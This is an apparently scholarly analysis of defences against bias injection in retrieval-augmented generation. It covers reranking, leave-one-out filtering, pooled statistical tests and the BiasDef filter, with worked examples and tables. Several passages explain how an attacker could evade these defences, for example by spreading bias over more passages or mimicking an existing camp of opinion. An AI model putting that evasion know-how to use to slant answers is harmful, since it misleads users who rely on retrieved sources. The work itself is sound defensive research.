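Gong and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack, *Topic-FlipRAG*, which adds a string of oddly combined words. One was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity can expose such a string, but they found the filter inadequate. The filter has less to detect in bias injection, because the passages are fluent throughout.

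Wu and Saxena checked the claims in benign and injected passages with WikiCheck, a fact-checking tool that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information to judge. They ran it sentence by sentence because it cannot handle long texts.

| Passages | Sentences the tool could judge | Supported, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29% | 63% |
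| Injected, positive | 31% | 73% |
| Injected, negative | 32% | 79% |

At these rates, WikiCheck would mark as refuted about 11 of every 100 sentences in benign passages, compared with eight in positive injected passages and seven in negative ones. A filter that dropped the passages with the most refuted sentences would therefore tend to drop benign material first. Wu and Saxena suggest that a language model writing a persuasive article tends to use well-known facts, which are also the easiest for a fact-checker to confirm.

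The test supports the claim that WikiCheck cannot tell injected passages from benign ones, but it is weak evidence that the injected passages are true. WikiCheck marked 37% of the sentences it could judge in benign pages as refuted. Some of those sentences are surely true, because a sentence that makes sense in its paragraph can appear false when read alone, and Wu and Saxena acknowledge that the tool makes mistakes. A check this noisy could also miss false statements in injected text.

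Another common defence is to tell the model to be sceptical. Wu and Saxena told the model to consider the arguments and evidence carefully and to reach its own conclusion rather than merely summarise the passages. All the shifts in answers reported above occurred despite these instructions, so the instructions do not stop the attack. The results do not show how much the instructions help, since that would require asking the same questions without them.

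Instructing the model to read critically will probably help little. Critical reading can expose bad arguments, but the injected passages contain reasonable ones, and the evidence that would answer them has dropped out of the retrieved set. The instructions also do not mention that someone may have chosen the passages for their slant. Asking for a conclusion may even make matters worse, because a conclusion presents the sources' view as the model's own, whereas a plain summary could at least show the reader that all five sources agree. A fairer test of a sceptical model would instruct it to name the viewpoints missing from the sources.

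### Reranking for diversity

If the attack works by filling the retrieved set with one view, an obvious response is to choose a more varied set. Carbonell and Goldstein introduced a standard method for this in 1998, called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks passages one at a time, and each time it takes the passage $d$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(q,d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d'\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d'),$$

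where $q$ is the question and $S$ contains the passages already chosen. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises resemblance to the most similar passage in $S$. Wu and Saxena gave the two terms equal weight, $\lambda=0.5$.

Suppose MMR has already chosen an injected passage with relevance 0.84. The next choice might be among these four, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first choice | MMR value |
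|---|---|---|---|
| injected, near copy of the first | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| injected, same side, different argument | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| benign, opposing side | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| benign, barely on topic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

MMR rejects the near copy, as intended. But it ranks an injected passage that makes a different argument for the same side above the opposing passage, because it penalises similar text, not similar opinions. Varying the articles therefore helps the attacker. MMR ranks first a passage that barely concerns the question, since off-topic text easily differs from the passages already selected.

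SMART, which Li, Hu and Wan proposed in 2024, evaluates sets of passages. It builds a matrix from the passages' relevance, their similarity to each other, and a language model's predictions of which ones contradict each other, then looks for a set whose submatrix has a large determinant. Ignoring contradictions, the determinant for two equally relevant passages with similarity $s$ is proportional to $1-s^2$. A pair with similarity 0.6 therefore gets 0.64, more than three times the 0.19 of a pair with similarity 0.9. Like MMR, SMART is good at excluding copies but penalises a second argument for the same side less.

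In Wu and Saxena's tests with five and ten injected passages, MMR and SMART cut the injected share of the retrieved set by a factor of nearly five, but the share stayed above 19%. MMR probably still admits injected passages because it chooses its first passage by relevance alone, with nothing yet to compare it with, and the most relevant passage is almost always an injected one. Increasing the penalty for similarity does not change that first choice.

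Much of the benign material was lost. The next table shows how many of the five passages were benign and relevant, calculated from the percentage losses that Wu and Saxena report. Without an attack or a defence, the number was 3.2.

| Defence | One passage injected | Ten passages injected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| MMR | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| SMART | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Both methods preserve relevant passages that the attack would otherwise displace when ten passages are injected, but they remove more than the attack does when there is only one. In that case, the attack alone would have left 2.7 relevant passages. Both do better under heavier attack because they avoid choosing repeatedly from a large group of similar texts. But an operator can't turn them on only for the questions under attack, and Wu and Saxena note that every defence they tested also lowers the share of relevant passages when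 there is no attack.

The answers improved less than the retrieved sets did. Wu and Saxena compare the average bias shift of the answers under each method with the shift under their BiasDef filter. The undefended shift was 6.3 times as large as BiasDef's, MMR's 4.3 times and SMART's 3.8 times. Dividing these figures shows that MMR left about 68% of the undefended shift in the answers and SMART about 60%. (The paper also covers the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed, which retrieves with randomly altered copies of the question, but its figures are hard to reconcile.)

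Removing about four fifths of the injected passages leaves more than half of the effect, partly because the answer figures average over all three attack sizes, and reranking can do little about a single injected passage. The passages around a remaining injected one may also matter. If the retrieved set has one sharply argued injected article, one or two relevant benign pages and a couple of passages on other subjects, the article supplies much of what the model can use. In the worst cases, there were about 0.85 injected passages for every relevant benign one. The shift also includes random variation between answers, which no defence can remove.

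### Removing one passage at a time

Some filters judge a passage by its effect on the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe one for factual questions. The system first answers with all five passages, then five more times with a different passage left out each time. Each passage $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\,\max(0,\Delta H_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The filter discards the passage with the highest score and answers again. On a set of factual questions with 10% of the documents poisoned, this reduced the attack's success rate from 10.1% to zero, although only 69 questions had a poisoned document among the retrieved candidates.

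Kumar and colleagues explicitly exclude opinion manipulation, such as *FlippedRAG*, from the attacks that *RAGuard* is meant to stop, because the filter needs a question with roughly one correct answer. When a factual answer changes after the system drops a document, the change is a warning sign. But an answer about carbon regulation will change with its sources even when all of them are benign, so a change is weak evidence of an attack. Kumar and colleagues also report that the filter can flag harmless passages that are opinionated or contain unique information.

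Another weakness they identify is that if several poisoned documents support each other, removing any one of them hardly changes the answer. Their main experiments had at most one poisoned document among the five, whereas bias injection with five passages usually fills four or five places.

Together, these weaknesses could make the filter discard benign passages instead of injected ones. Suppose four injected passages support stricter carbon regulation and one benign passage opposes it. Removing any one injected passage barely changes the answer, so the similarity is perhaps 0.97 and the score 0.03. Removing the benign passage takes the counterarguments out of the answer, so the similarity might fall to 0.85. The model may also become more certain, which raises the score above 0.15. The filter would then discard the only benign passage.

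## Why does stronger bias make injected passages easier to detect?

An injected passage has to rank high for the question and lean away from the benign average, and a defender can measure both properties. Wu and Saxena describe a tension in the attacker's strategy, since a passage that leans further shifts the answer more but also stands out more from the benign passages.

Because of the need to rank high, the defender only has to examine the candidate pool, the 20 passages from which a filter picks the retrieved set. High relevance alone is weak evidence of an attack, since a good benign article on the question should have it too. It also does little to restrict bias. If all embeddings have length 1 and the polarization axis is at right angles to the question's embedding, then

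$$\mathrm{Sim}(q,d)^2+\mathrm{PS}(d)^2\le 1,$$

because the two terms are the squared lengths of perpendicular parts of the same vector. A passage with a relevance of 0.84 could still score up to 0.54 in either direction. The main restraint on the attacker is therefore the risk that an extreme score gives the passage away.

The injected passages in Wu and Saxena's experiments did have extreme scores. The first version of their paper used a stricter criterion for bias, requiring a passage to score more extremely than every benign passage on the question. About 82% of the negative passages and 87% of the positive ones met it. Each question had ten benign passages, and an eleventh benign passage would be the most extreme on a given side about one time in 11. A defender who somehow knew the ten benign scores and flagged everything beyond them on that side would therefore catch more than 80% of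 the passages biased in that direction, with a false-positive rate of about 9%.

### How much detectability a shift requires

Suppose an operator tests each passage by its polarization score alone. Let $P$ be the distribution of benign scores on a question and $Q$ the distribution of injected ones. Any such test amounts to choosing a set $A$ of scores that trigger an alarm, so its false-positive rate is $P(A)$ and its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

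$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert .$$

This distance therefore equals the largest gap between true-positive and false-positive rates that any test of single passages can reach. At a distance of 0, the score is useless for detection, and at 1, some test separates the two groups perfectly.

Gibbs and Su give an equivalent definition, which connects detectability to bias. The distance is half the largest difference between the averages of $h$ under $P$ and $Q$, where $h$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1. If all scores lie in a range of width $R$ with midpoint $c$, then $h(x)=2(x-c)/R$ is such a function. Writing $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ for the average benign and injected scores,

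$$\frac12\cdot\frac2R\,\lvert\mu_Q-\mu_P\rvert\le d_{TV}(P,Q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lvert\mu_Q-\mu_P\rvert\le R\,d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

Now let injected passages fill $m$ of the $k$ places in the retrieved set, and assume that the benign passages they push out are typical. The average shift $\bar\Delta$ of the set is $m/k$ times the difference between the two averages, which gives

$$\bar\Delta\le\frac mk\,R\,d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

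This reference derives the bound in standard steps; it does not come from the papers on bias injection. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) shows that the difference between averages can reach the limit. This happens when the injected distribution matches the benign one, except that some passages have moved from the very bottom of the range to the very top.

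If the injected scores have the same distribution as the benign ones, the distance is zero and so is the average shift, which means an attacker whose passages are undetectable by their scores gains no shift. For a given shift, the bound implies a distance of at least $k\bar\Delta/(mR)$, so injecting fewer passages requires each to be more detectable. With $k=5$ and scores in a range of width 1, a shift of 0.2 requires a distance of at least 0.2 with five injected passages and at least 0.5 with two. With only one, the distance must be 1.

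In the first version of Wu and Saxena's paper, five negative passages moved the average score of the retrieved set by about 0.11, at an adversarial recall of 0.93. This shift would require a distance of only about 0.06 if scores could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, or 0.3 if they spanned a range of 0.4. The actual passages were easier to detect than either distance requires, since the test against ten known benign scores reaches a gap of more than 0.7. A more careful attacker might therefore cause the same shift with passages that are harder to detect.

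Detectability also rises steadily with bias in the more ordinary case where benign scores follow a normal distribution and injected scores follow the same distribution, shifted by some number of standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the two averages then gives the largest gap between the shares of injected and benign passages flagged.

| Shift of injected scores, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
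|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 91% |

The bound covers only the average polarization score, not the kinds of argument behind it. It also doesn't apply if the replaced passages all come from the same side. If the three lowest-ranked passages in a retrieved set all oppose regulation, replacing them with a balanced group shifts the average toward support, even though the new passages are typical of the corpus.

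### Two honest camps

Suppose half of the benign passages on carbon regulation support stricter rules and score 1.1, and the other half oppose them and score 0.3. The average is 0.7. The attacker adds only supporting passages, each scoring 1.1, and five of them fill the retrieved set. The set's average rises from 0.7 to 1.1, the highest it can reach, although each injected passage looks exactly like one written by an honest supporter.

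The shift here equals the bound of 0.4, which is the range of 0.8 times the total variation distance of 0.5. But the test that achieves the gap of 0.5 between true-positive and false-positive rates flags every supporting passage. It catches all the injected passages and half of the benign ones, so removing what it flags would remove one side of the debate completely. Flagging a random tenth of the supporting passages would cut the false-positive rate to 5%, but the true-positive rate would fall to 10%. No test of single scores can achieve a ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate higher than two to one, because a supporting score is only twice as common among injected passages as among benign ones.

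An operator therefore can't tell from the total variation distance whether a usable test exists. Two normal distributions 1.35 standard deviations apart also have a distance of 0.5, but a test on them catches 38% of the injected passages at a 5% false-positive rate. It can do so because shifting a normal distribution creates scores that are rare among benign passages, whereas an attacker who joins an existing camp creates no such scores.

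A set of passages can still be suspicious when none of its members is. As in the earlier counting example, five benign passages all support regulation with probability 1/32, so they all fall on the same side, whichever it is, with probability 1/16. An attack that fills all five places always produces this pattern. The gap between true-positive and false-positive rate is then 15/16, compared with 1/2 for single passages. (The calculation counts both sides because the operator doesn't know which side the attacker favours.)

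Gibbs and Su describe the Hellinger affinity, a measure of overlap between two distributions that is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they never overlap. They also give the rule that affinities multiply for independent items, which explains why evidence builds up so fast. In this example, the affinity is about 0.71 for one passage and $0.71^5\approx0.18$ for five.

An attacker can avoid the telltale pattern by accepting a weaker bias. At least four of five passages fall on the same side in 37.5% of sets without injected passages, so a four-to-one split would raise little suspicion. It would still move the average from 0.7 to 0.94, which is 60% of the maximum shift.

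The operator might instead count the passages on each side in the whole candidate pool. Among 20 benign passages, 15 or more fall on the same side with a probability of about 0.04. An alarm set at 15 detects the attack 62% of the time if ten of the 20 passages are injected, but only 15% of the time if five are. Five injected passages are enough to fill the retrieved set if they rank first, and the other 15 then make the attack harder to detect without reducing its effect on the answer.

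### Testing passages together

Statisticians have studied problems of this kind under the name of sparse mixtures. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states the general problem as a choice between two hypotheses about $N$ independent observations:

$$H_0:\ X_i\sim F,\qquad\qquad H_1:\ X_i\sim(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon G .$$

For bias injection, $F$ would be the distribution of benign scores, $G$ the distribution of injected scores, and $\varepsilon$ the injected share of the pool. For example, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.25 if the attacker had placed five of the pool's 20 passages. The question is whether the pool contains any injected passages, not which ones.

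Suppose the operator knows the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of benign scores on the question. A simple pooled test adds up how far the $n$ scores lie from the benign average:

$$Z=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathrm{PS}(d_i)-\mu\bigr).$$

Without an attack, and with independent passages, $Z$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $m$ of the passages lean toward the attacker's side by an extra $s$ standard deviations each, the sum rises by $ms\sigma$, and the average of $Z$ becomes

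$$\frac{ms}{\sqrt n}.$$

The alternative is to test each passage separately and raise an alarm if any score is extreme enough. The threshold must be strict because 20 passages give 20 chances of a false alarm. If scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.02 standard deviations per passage produces a false alarm in about 5% of clean pools, the same rate as a threshold of 1.96 on $Z$. The table compares the two tests for three attacks on a pool of 20.

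| Injected passages | Extra lean of each, in standard deviations | Average of $Z$ | Pooled test raises alarm | Single-passage test raises alarm | Share of injected passages flagged singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 10% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.35 | 92% | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.24 | 61% | 22% | 2% |

A single extreme passage barely changes the pooled sum but has an even chance of exceeding the single-passage limit. Five extreme passages set off both tests. Ten weak passages each look ordinary, and the single-passage test misses 98% of them, but together they move the sum enough to set off the pooled test in most cases.

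The pooled statistic depends on $m$ and $s$ only through their product, so dividing the same total bias among more passages makes each passage harder to detect but leaves the pooled statistic unchanged. Ten passages that each lean by 1.5 standard deviations produce the same average $Z$ of 3.35 as five that lean by 3, but the chance that the single-passage test flags each one falls from 49% to about 6%.

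This is clearest when the operator applies the test to the retrieved set alone. The set's average shift is $ms\sigma/k$, so the average of $Z$ is $\sqrt k$ times that shift, measured in standard deviations. With five passages, moving the set's average by one standard deviation raises the average of $Z$ by 2.24, whether five passages each lean by 1 standard deviation or two each lean by 2.5. The attacker can't change the set's average without changing the test statistic, because both come from the same sum. Small shifts still usually escape detection on any one question, since a shift of half a standard deviation sets off the alarm only about 20% of the time.

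An attacker gains little by adding more passages than the model reads, because the extra ones hardly change the retrieved set. But they raise the average of $Z$ in the candidate pool, which doubles if ten passages with the same bias enter instead of five.

### Which test suits which attack

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare tests of this kind for large numbers of measurements. The Max test, like the single-passage test above, raises an alarm if the largest deviation exceeds a limit. Analysis of variance (ANOVA), in the simplest version of their problem, adds up the squares of all the deviations. They found that ANOVA is essentially the best choice when at least about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ measurements have shifted, and that the Max test is best when no more than about $n^{1/4}$ have. For 20 passages, these values are roughly 4.5 and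 2.1. The formulas apply as $n$ grows very large, so they are only a rough guide for such a small pool, but they agree with the pattern in the table.

Because ANOVA squares the deviations, an attacker can evade it more easily than the plain sum by splitting the bias across more passages. Injecting $m$ passages with a lean of $s$ adds $ms^2$ to the expected sum of squares, so five passages with a lean of 3 add 45, while ten with a lean of 1.5 add only 22.5. Splitting does not weaken the plain sum like this because the injected passages all lean in the same direction, so their deviations add up. But the plain sum would miss an attack that added equal numbers of extreme passages on both sides. Such an attack would leave the average score unchanged and might make the answer more confused or polarised.

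Between the two limits, both the Max test and ANOVA can fail. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a method called higher criticism, which they credit to the statistician John Tukey. It counts how many deviations exceed each possible limit $t$ and compares the count with the number expected by chance. If $N(t)$ is the count and $p(t)$ the probability that one benign deviation exceeds $t$ in either direction, the statistic is

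$$HC=\sup_{t>0}\frac{N(t)-n\,p(t)}{\sqrt{n\,p(t)\,(1-p(t))}} .$$

For example, one benign passage in 20 should exceed a limit of 1.96 standard deviations. If four of the 20 do, the count is about 3.1 standard deviations above expectation, even though none of the four may be extreme enough to trigger an alarm alone. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* reports that, in the large-sample limit, higher criticism detects contamination wherever any test can, for the normal distribution and several others. This makes it attractive when the operator doesn't know how many passages the attacker will use, though the advantage may be small with 20 passages.

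All of these tests need an accurate estimate of how benign scores are distributed, and the pooled test is especially sensitive to errors in it. If the operator's estimate of the benign average is wrong by half a standard deviation, the average of $Z$ for a clean pool of 20 is 2.24 from zero, the same distance as under the attack with ten weak passages. Dependence between passages also causes false alarms. Articles on the same topic often draw on the same reports or copy from each other. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of $Z$ grows from 1 to $1+(n-1)\rho$. With 20 passages, a correlation of 0.1 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 25%.

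Even a correct pooled alarm doesn't identify the injected passages. Arias-Castro and colleagues make the same point about ANOVA, which can show that some measurements have shifted without showing which. A filter such as BiasDef has to remove particular passages, and its theorems assume clearly separated groups. Against the attack with ten weak passages, the best threshold for single scores lies halfway between the two groups' average scores. On average, it would remove about seven of the ten injected passages and three of the ten benign ones, so about three of the ten remaining passages would still be the attacker's.

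## How does the BiasDef filter choose its threshold, and how well does it work?

The tests described so far require an estimate of how benign passages score on a question, which an operator seldom has. BiasDef, the filter Wu and Saxena propose, instead compares the candidates with each other. An attacker has to make injected passages highly relevant to get them retrieved, so these passages should rank at the top. BiasDef discards the most relevant candidates if they lean differently from the rest.

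### Finding the cut-off

BiasDef describes each of the 20 passages in the candidate pool by its relevance and its polarization score. The filter tries every possible relevance cut-off $t$ and measures how much the distribution of polarization scores differs between the passages above and below it. It chooses the cut-off with the largest difference and drops every passage above it. The model receives the five most relevant passages that remain.

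The threshold is therefore a limit on relevance, and the polarization scores only determine where it falls. The filter removes any passage whose relevance is above the limit, even if it is perfectly neutral, and keeps the rest, even those with extreme polarization scores.

To turn a handful of scores into a distribution, the revised version of the paper uses kernel density estimation. This method places a small, smooth bump on each score and averages the bumps. For $n$ passages, it gives

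$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-\mathrm{PS}(d_i)}{h}\right),$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ its width. BiasDef compares the resulting curves using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D(t)=\int \hat p_{\text{below}}(x)\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{\text{below}}(x)}{\hat p_{\text{above}}(x)}\,dx,\qquad t^*=\arg\max_t D(t).$$

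The divergence is zero if the two curves are identical, and large when many passages below the cut-off have scores that are rare above it.

### An example with ten passages

Suppose a pool has ten passages and an attacker wrote four of them. To simplify the arithmetic, this example replaces the smooth curves with two score bands, below 0.8 and 0.8 or above. It also adds half a passage to each band on each side of the cut-off so that no band is empty.

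| Relevance | Polarization score | Source | Divergence with the cut-off just below this passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1.2 | injected | 0.20 |
| 0.84 | 1.1 | injected | 0.50 |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | injected | 0.85 |
| 0.81 | 1.3 | injected | 1.31 |
| 0.78 | 0.4 | benign | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | benign | 1.09 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | benign | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.3 | benign | 0.42 |
| 0.66 | 0.7 | benign | 0.19 |
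| 0.63 | 0.6 | benign | – |

With the cut-off below the fourth passage, all four passages above it are in the high band. After adding the halves, the high band's share is 4.5/5 = 0.9 above the cut-off. Below it, one passage in six is in the high band, which gives 1.5/7 ≈ 0.214. The divergence is

$$0.214\,\ln\frac{0.214}{0.9}+0.786\,\ln\frac{0.786}{0.1}\approx-0.31+1.62=1.31 .$$

No other cut-off does better, so the filter drops the four injected passages and hands the next five to the model.

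The benign passage with a score of 0.9 creates another peak, at 1.09, which is harmless here. But if the benign passage with a score of 0.4 had been relevant enough to rank third, ahead of two injected ones, the peak of 1.31 would disappear and the peak of 1.09 would be the highest. The filter would then discard two benign passages along with the four injected ones.

### How the first version worked

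The first version of the filter, which Wu and Saxena published in November 2025, has two steps to repair errors like this one. It also sorts scores into narrow bins instead of using smooth curves, and measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the scores above the cut-off to those below.

After finding the cut-off, the first version tries to unflag benign passages. It moves the flagged passage whose score is closest to those of the unflagged group into that group and recalculates the divergence. If the divergence rises, the passage stays unflagged and the filter tests the next one. In the variant just described, this step would unflag the benign passage with a score of 0.4 but not the one with 0.9.

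The other step looks for injected passages that fell below the cut-off. Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of the flagged passages and $V$ their covariance matrix. The filter also flags any passage $d$ with

$$\sqrt{(E_d(d)-\mu)\,V^{-1}(E_d(d)-\mu)^{\top}}<T .$$

The left side is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a passage lies from the centre of the flagged group and gives less weight to directions in which that group varies a lot. An injected article with an unusual opening might have modest relevance but still resemble the other injected articles closely enough for this step to catch it.

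This rule has two practical problems. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so a covariance matrix calculated from ten or so embeddings has no inverse, and the formula needs adjusting before anyone can use it. Wu and Saxena also tuned $T$ on validation data, and an operator would need examples of attacks to do the same. The revised filter has no such limit to tune, but also no way to correct a badly placed cut-off.

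### What the three theorems prove

The revised version supports the filter with three theorems. Theorem 1 covers the ideal case, in which every injected passage is more relevant than every benign one. If the two groups also have different distributions of polarization scores, the cut-off with the largest divergence separates them exactly.

The proof relies on the fact that KL divergence is convex: the divergence of a mixture is at most the corresponding average of the divergences of its parts. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of benign scores and $p_1$ that of injected ones. If the cut-off is too high, all the passages above it are injected, and a share $w$ of those below it are injected too. Convexity then gives

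$$D\bigl((1-w)p_0+w\,p_1\,\big\|\,p_1\bigr)\le(1-w)\,D(p_0\,\|\,p_1).$$

If the cut-off is too low, all the passages below it are benign, and so are a share $v$ of those above it:

$$D\bigl(p_0\,\big\|\,(1-v)p_1+v\,p_0\bigr)\le(1-v)\,D(p_0\,\|\,p_1).$$

At the true boundary, $w$ and $v$ are both zero and the divergence equals $D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$. Any other cut-off mixes the two groups and lowers the divergence. This argument assumes that, within each group, a passage's score does not depend on its relevance. It also applies to the true distributions, not to estimates from a few passages.

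The first version needed the stronger assumption that the two groups' scores don't overlap either, and its proof has a gap. The divergence is infinite for every cut-off at or below the true boundary, because the flagged group has scores in bins where the other group has none. This means the boundary doesn't stand out from the lower cut-offs. The filter adds a small constant to each bin to avoid infinite values, but the proof leaves this constant out. The argument above avoids the problem as long as $p_1$ is positive wherever $p_0$ is, which is true of smooth curves with long tails.

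The revised theorem allows scores to overlap, so it also covers the case of two honest camps, where injected passages have the same scores as honest supporters of regulation. If all the injected passages rank above the benign ones in relevance, the top of the ranking contains only supporters and the rest is mixed. Relevance then separates the injected passages from the benign ones, and the change in the mixture shows where the attack ends.

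However, the relevance condition is hard to meet. About 90% of the negative passages on WIKI-BALANCE outranked every benign passage. If each of ten injected passages independently had a 90% chance of doing so, all ten would outrank every benign passage on only 35% of questions.

Theorem 2 deals with pools of limited size. It puts an upper limit on the filter's errors, one of which is the injected share of the passages it keeps. Wu and Saxena call this share the FDR, or false discovery rate, although statisticians normally use that term for the benign share of what a test flags. For $n$ passages, the limit has the form

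$$\text{error}\le C\,n^{-2/5},$$

where $C$ gets smaller as the chi-squared divergence between the groups' scores grows. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, this divergence is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\int\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

The exponent is the usual one for kernel density estimates. Increasing the bump width $h$ blurs the curve, causing an error proportional to $h^2$, while decreasing it leaves more random noise, proportional to $1/\sqrt{nh}$. The total error is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, and both errors then shrink as $n^{-2/5}$.

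The strength of the bias enters the theorem through the chi-squared divergence. If benign scores are normally distributed and injected scores have the same distribution shifted by $s$ standard deviations, the divergence is $e^{s^2}-1$. This is 0.28 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 1.7 for one and 54 for two, so the limit on the errors falls quickly as bias increases.

A rate like $n^{-2/5}$ describes behavior for large $n$, but a pool of 20 is small. The factor $20^{-2/5}$ is about 0.30, and halving it would take 5.7 times as many passages, or about 113. Without knowing $C$, an operator can't tell whether the limit for 20 passages is useful or above 100%.

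Theorem 3 covers the realistic case in which some benign passages are more relevant than some injected ones. It gives two error bounds, which both grow with the overlap in relevance. Both bounds hold at once only if the cut-off is where the relevance densities of the two groups are equal, and the proof does not show that BiasDef puts it there.

The filter's errors depend on where the cut-off is set as well as on how much the benign and injected relevance scores overlap. Suppose benign relevance averages 0.70 and injected relevance 0.80, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cut-off at 0.75, where the densities are equal, would remove 16% of the benign passages and keep 16% of the injected ones. Raising it to 0.80 would remove only 2% of the benign passages but keep half of the injected ones.

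Wu and Saxena also claim that a stronger bias always makes an attack easier to detect. They cite Theorems 1 and 3, but the chi-squared divergence appears only in Theorem 2. Theorem 2 doesn't prove the claim either, because it only gives an upper limit on error. If more bias lowers the limit from 40% to 30%, the actual error could still rise from 10% to 20%. The error itself does fall as bias rises for the shifted normal distributions in the previous section, but only because of how that model defines bias.

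### Results against the attack

Wu and Saxena tested the filter on their own attack. The table below shows results from the first version on the 452 WIKI-BALANCE questions, answered by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The bias shifts are calculated from the percentages in the paper. Benign recall is the share of the five retrieved passages that were benign and labelled as relevant to the question.

| Passages injected | Benign recall, undefended | Benign recall, BiasDef | Shift of answers, undefended | Shift of answers, BiasDef |
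|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 negative | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 5 negative | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| 10 negative | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.079 | 0.020 |
| 1 positive | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| 5 positive | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| 10 positive | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.122 | 0.015 |

When an attacker injects five or ten passages, the filter raises the number of relevant benign passages retrieved per question from almost none to about two. With only one injected passage, it slightly lowers benign recall but still reduces the shift in the answers by at least two thirds.

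The first version reports that BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 8.8. That number is consistent with averaging the ratios from the six rows, which gives great weight to the row with one positive passage, where the ratio is about 20. Dividing the average shift without a defense by the average shift with BiasDef gives 6.3, the figure used earlier to compare the filter with reranking. This is the better summary because a tiny denominator in one row can't dominate it.

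The size of the reduction depends more on the dataset than on the model. Averaged the same way as the 8.8, it was 6.1 for Llama-3-8B and 8.8 for GPT-4.1. By dataset, it was 8.8 on WIKI-BALANCE, 5.5 on HotpotQA and 2.7 on Reddit-Dialogues. Reddit-Dialogues also had the fewest injected passages that were both highly relevant and biased, so the filter had less of a pattern to find. The revised version reports reductions of 2.5 to 8.6.

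In the first version, BiasDef removed every injected passage from the retrieved set for about 73% of the questions. Injected passages made up 11% of the retrieved set after filtering, averaged over the six settings. If the 73% also covers all six settings, the remaining questions averaged about two injected passages out of five. The filter therefore tends to remove either all the injected passages or too few to stop much of the attack, as one would expect when a single cut-off applies to the whole group.

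Wu and Saxena also report evasion rates, the share of injected passages that got past the filter. They separate the rates for injected passages that were both more relevant and more extreme than every benign passage from the rates for the rest.

| Passages injected | Evasion rate, both properties | Evasion rate, at least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 negative | 29% | 86% |
| 5 negative | 20% | 60% |
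| 10 negative | 11% | 31% |
| 1 positive | 26% | 93% |
| 5 positive | 19% | 67% |
| 10 positive | 9% | 32% |

Passages that lacked at least one of the two properties evaded the filter about three times as often as passages with both. Some of them do little damage, because a biased passage with low relevance may never reach the top five, and a relevant passage with no lean hardly changes the answer. The more worrying ones are highly relevant and lean slightly less than the most extreme benign passage.

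The evasion rate falls as the attacker injects more passages, because a larger group changes the scores above the cut-off more clearly. The number of passages that evade the filter still rises, but very little between five and ten. About 75% of the generated passages had both properties. At that share, roughly 0.4 negative passages would evade the filter if the attacker injected one, 1.5 if they injected five, and 1.6 if they injected ten.

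The first version of BiasDef added 465 milliseconds per question on average, while generating the answer took several seconds. The filter needs no change to the language model, so an operator could add it to an existing system fairly easily.

### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the adversarial recall figures are doubtful, and the problem begins with one of the baselines, a defence from the same paper as the BRRA attack described earlier. Wu and Saxena also call this defence BRRA. It adds random noise to the question's embedding several times, retrieves passages for the original question and each noisy copy, and favours passages that appear often and rank high. The idea is that a passage optimised for one exact question should do worse when the question changes slightly.

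Adding random noise to the question's embedding should do little against bias injection. Wu and Saxena say this is because random noise barely changes an embedding's direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They put the similarity between the original and noisy questions above 0.9. Their noise setting seems too strong for that, because noise as long as the embedding itself would lower the similarity to about 0.71. Their conclusion still holds, since random noise is also nearly perpendicular to every passage and changes the order of the passages only slightly.

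Almost all the results for BRRA do match those of the undefended system. With five negative passages injected, the figures are:

| Measure | Undefended | BRRA |
|---|---|---|
| Benign recall | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Bias shift of the retrieved set | 0.113 | 0.117 |
| Bias shift of the answers | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| Adversarial recall | 0.93 | 0.19 |

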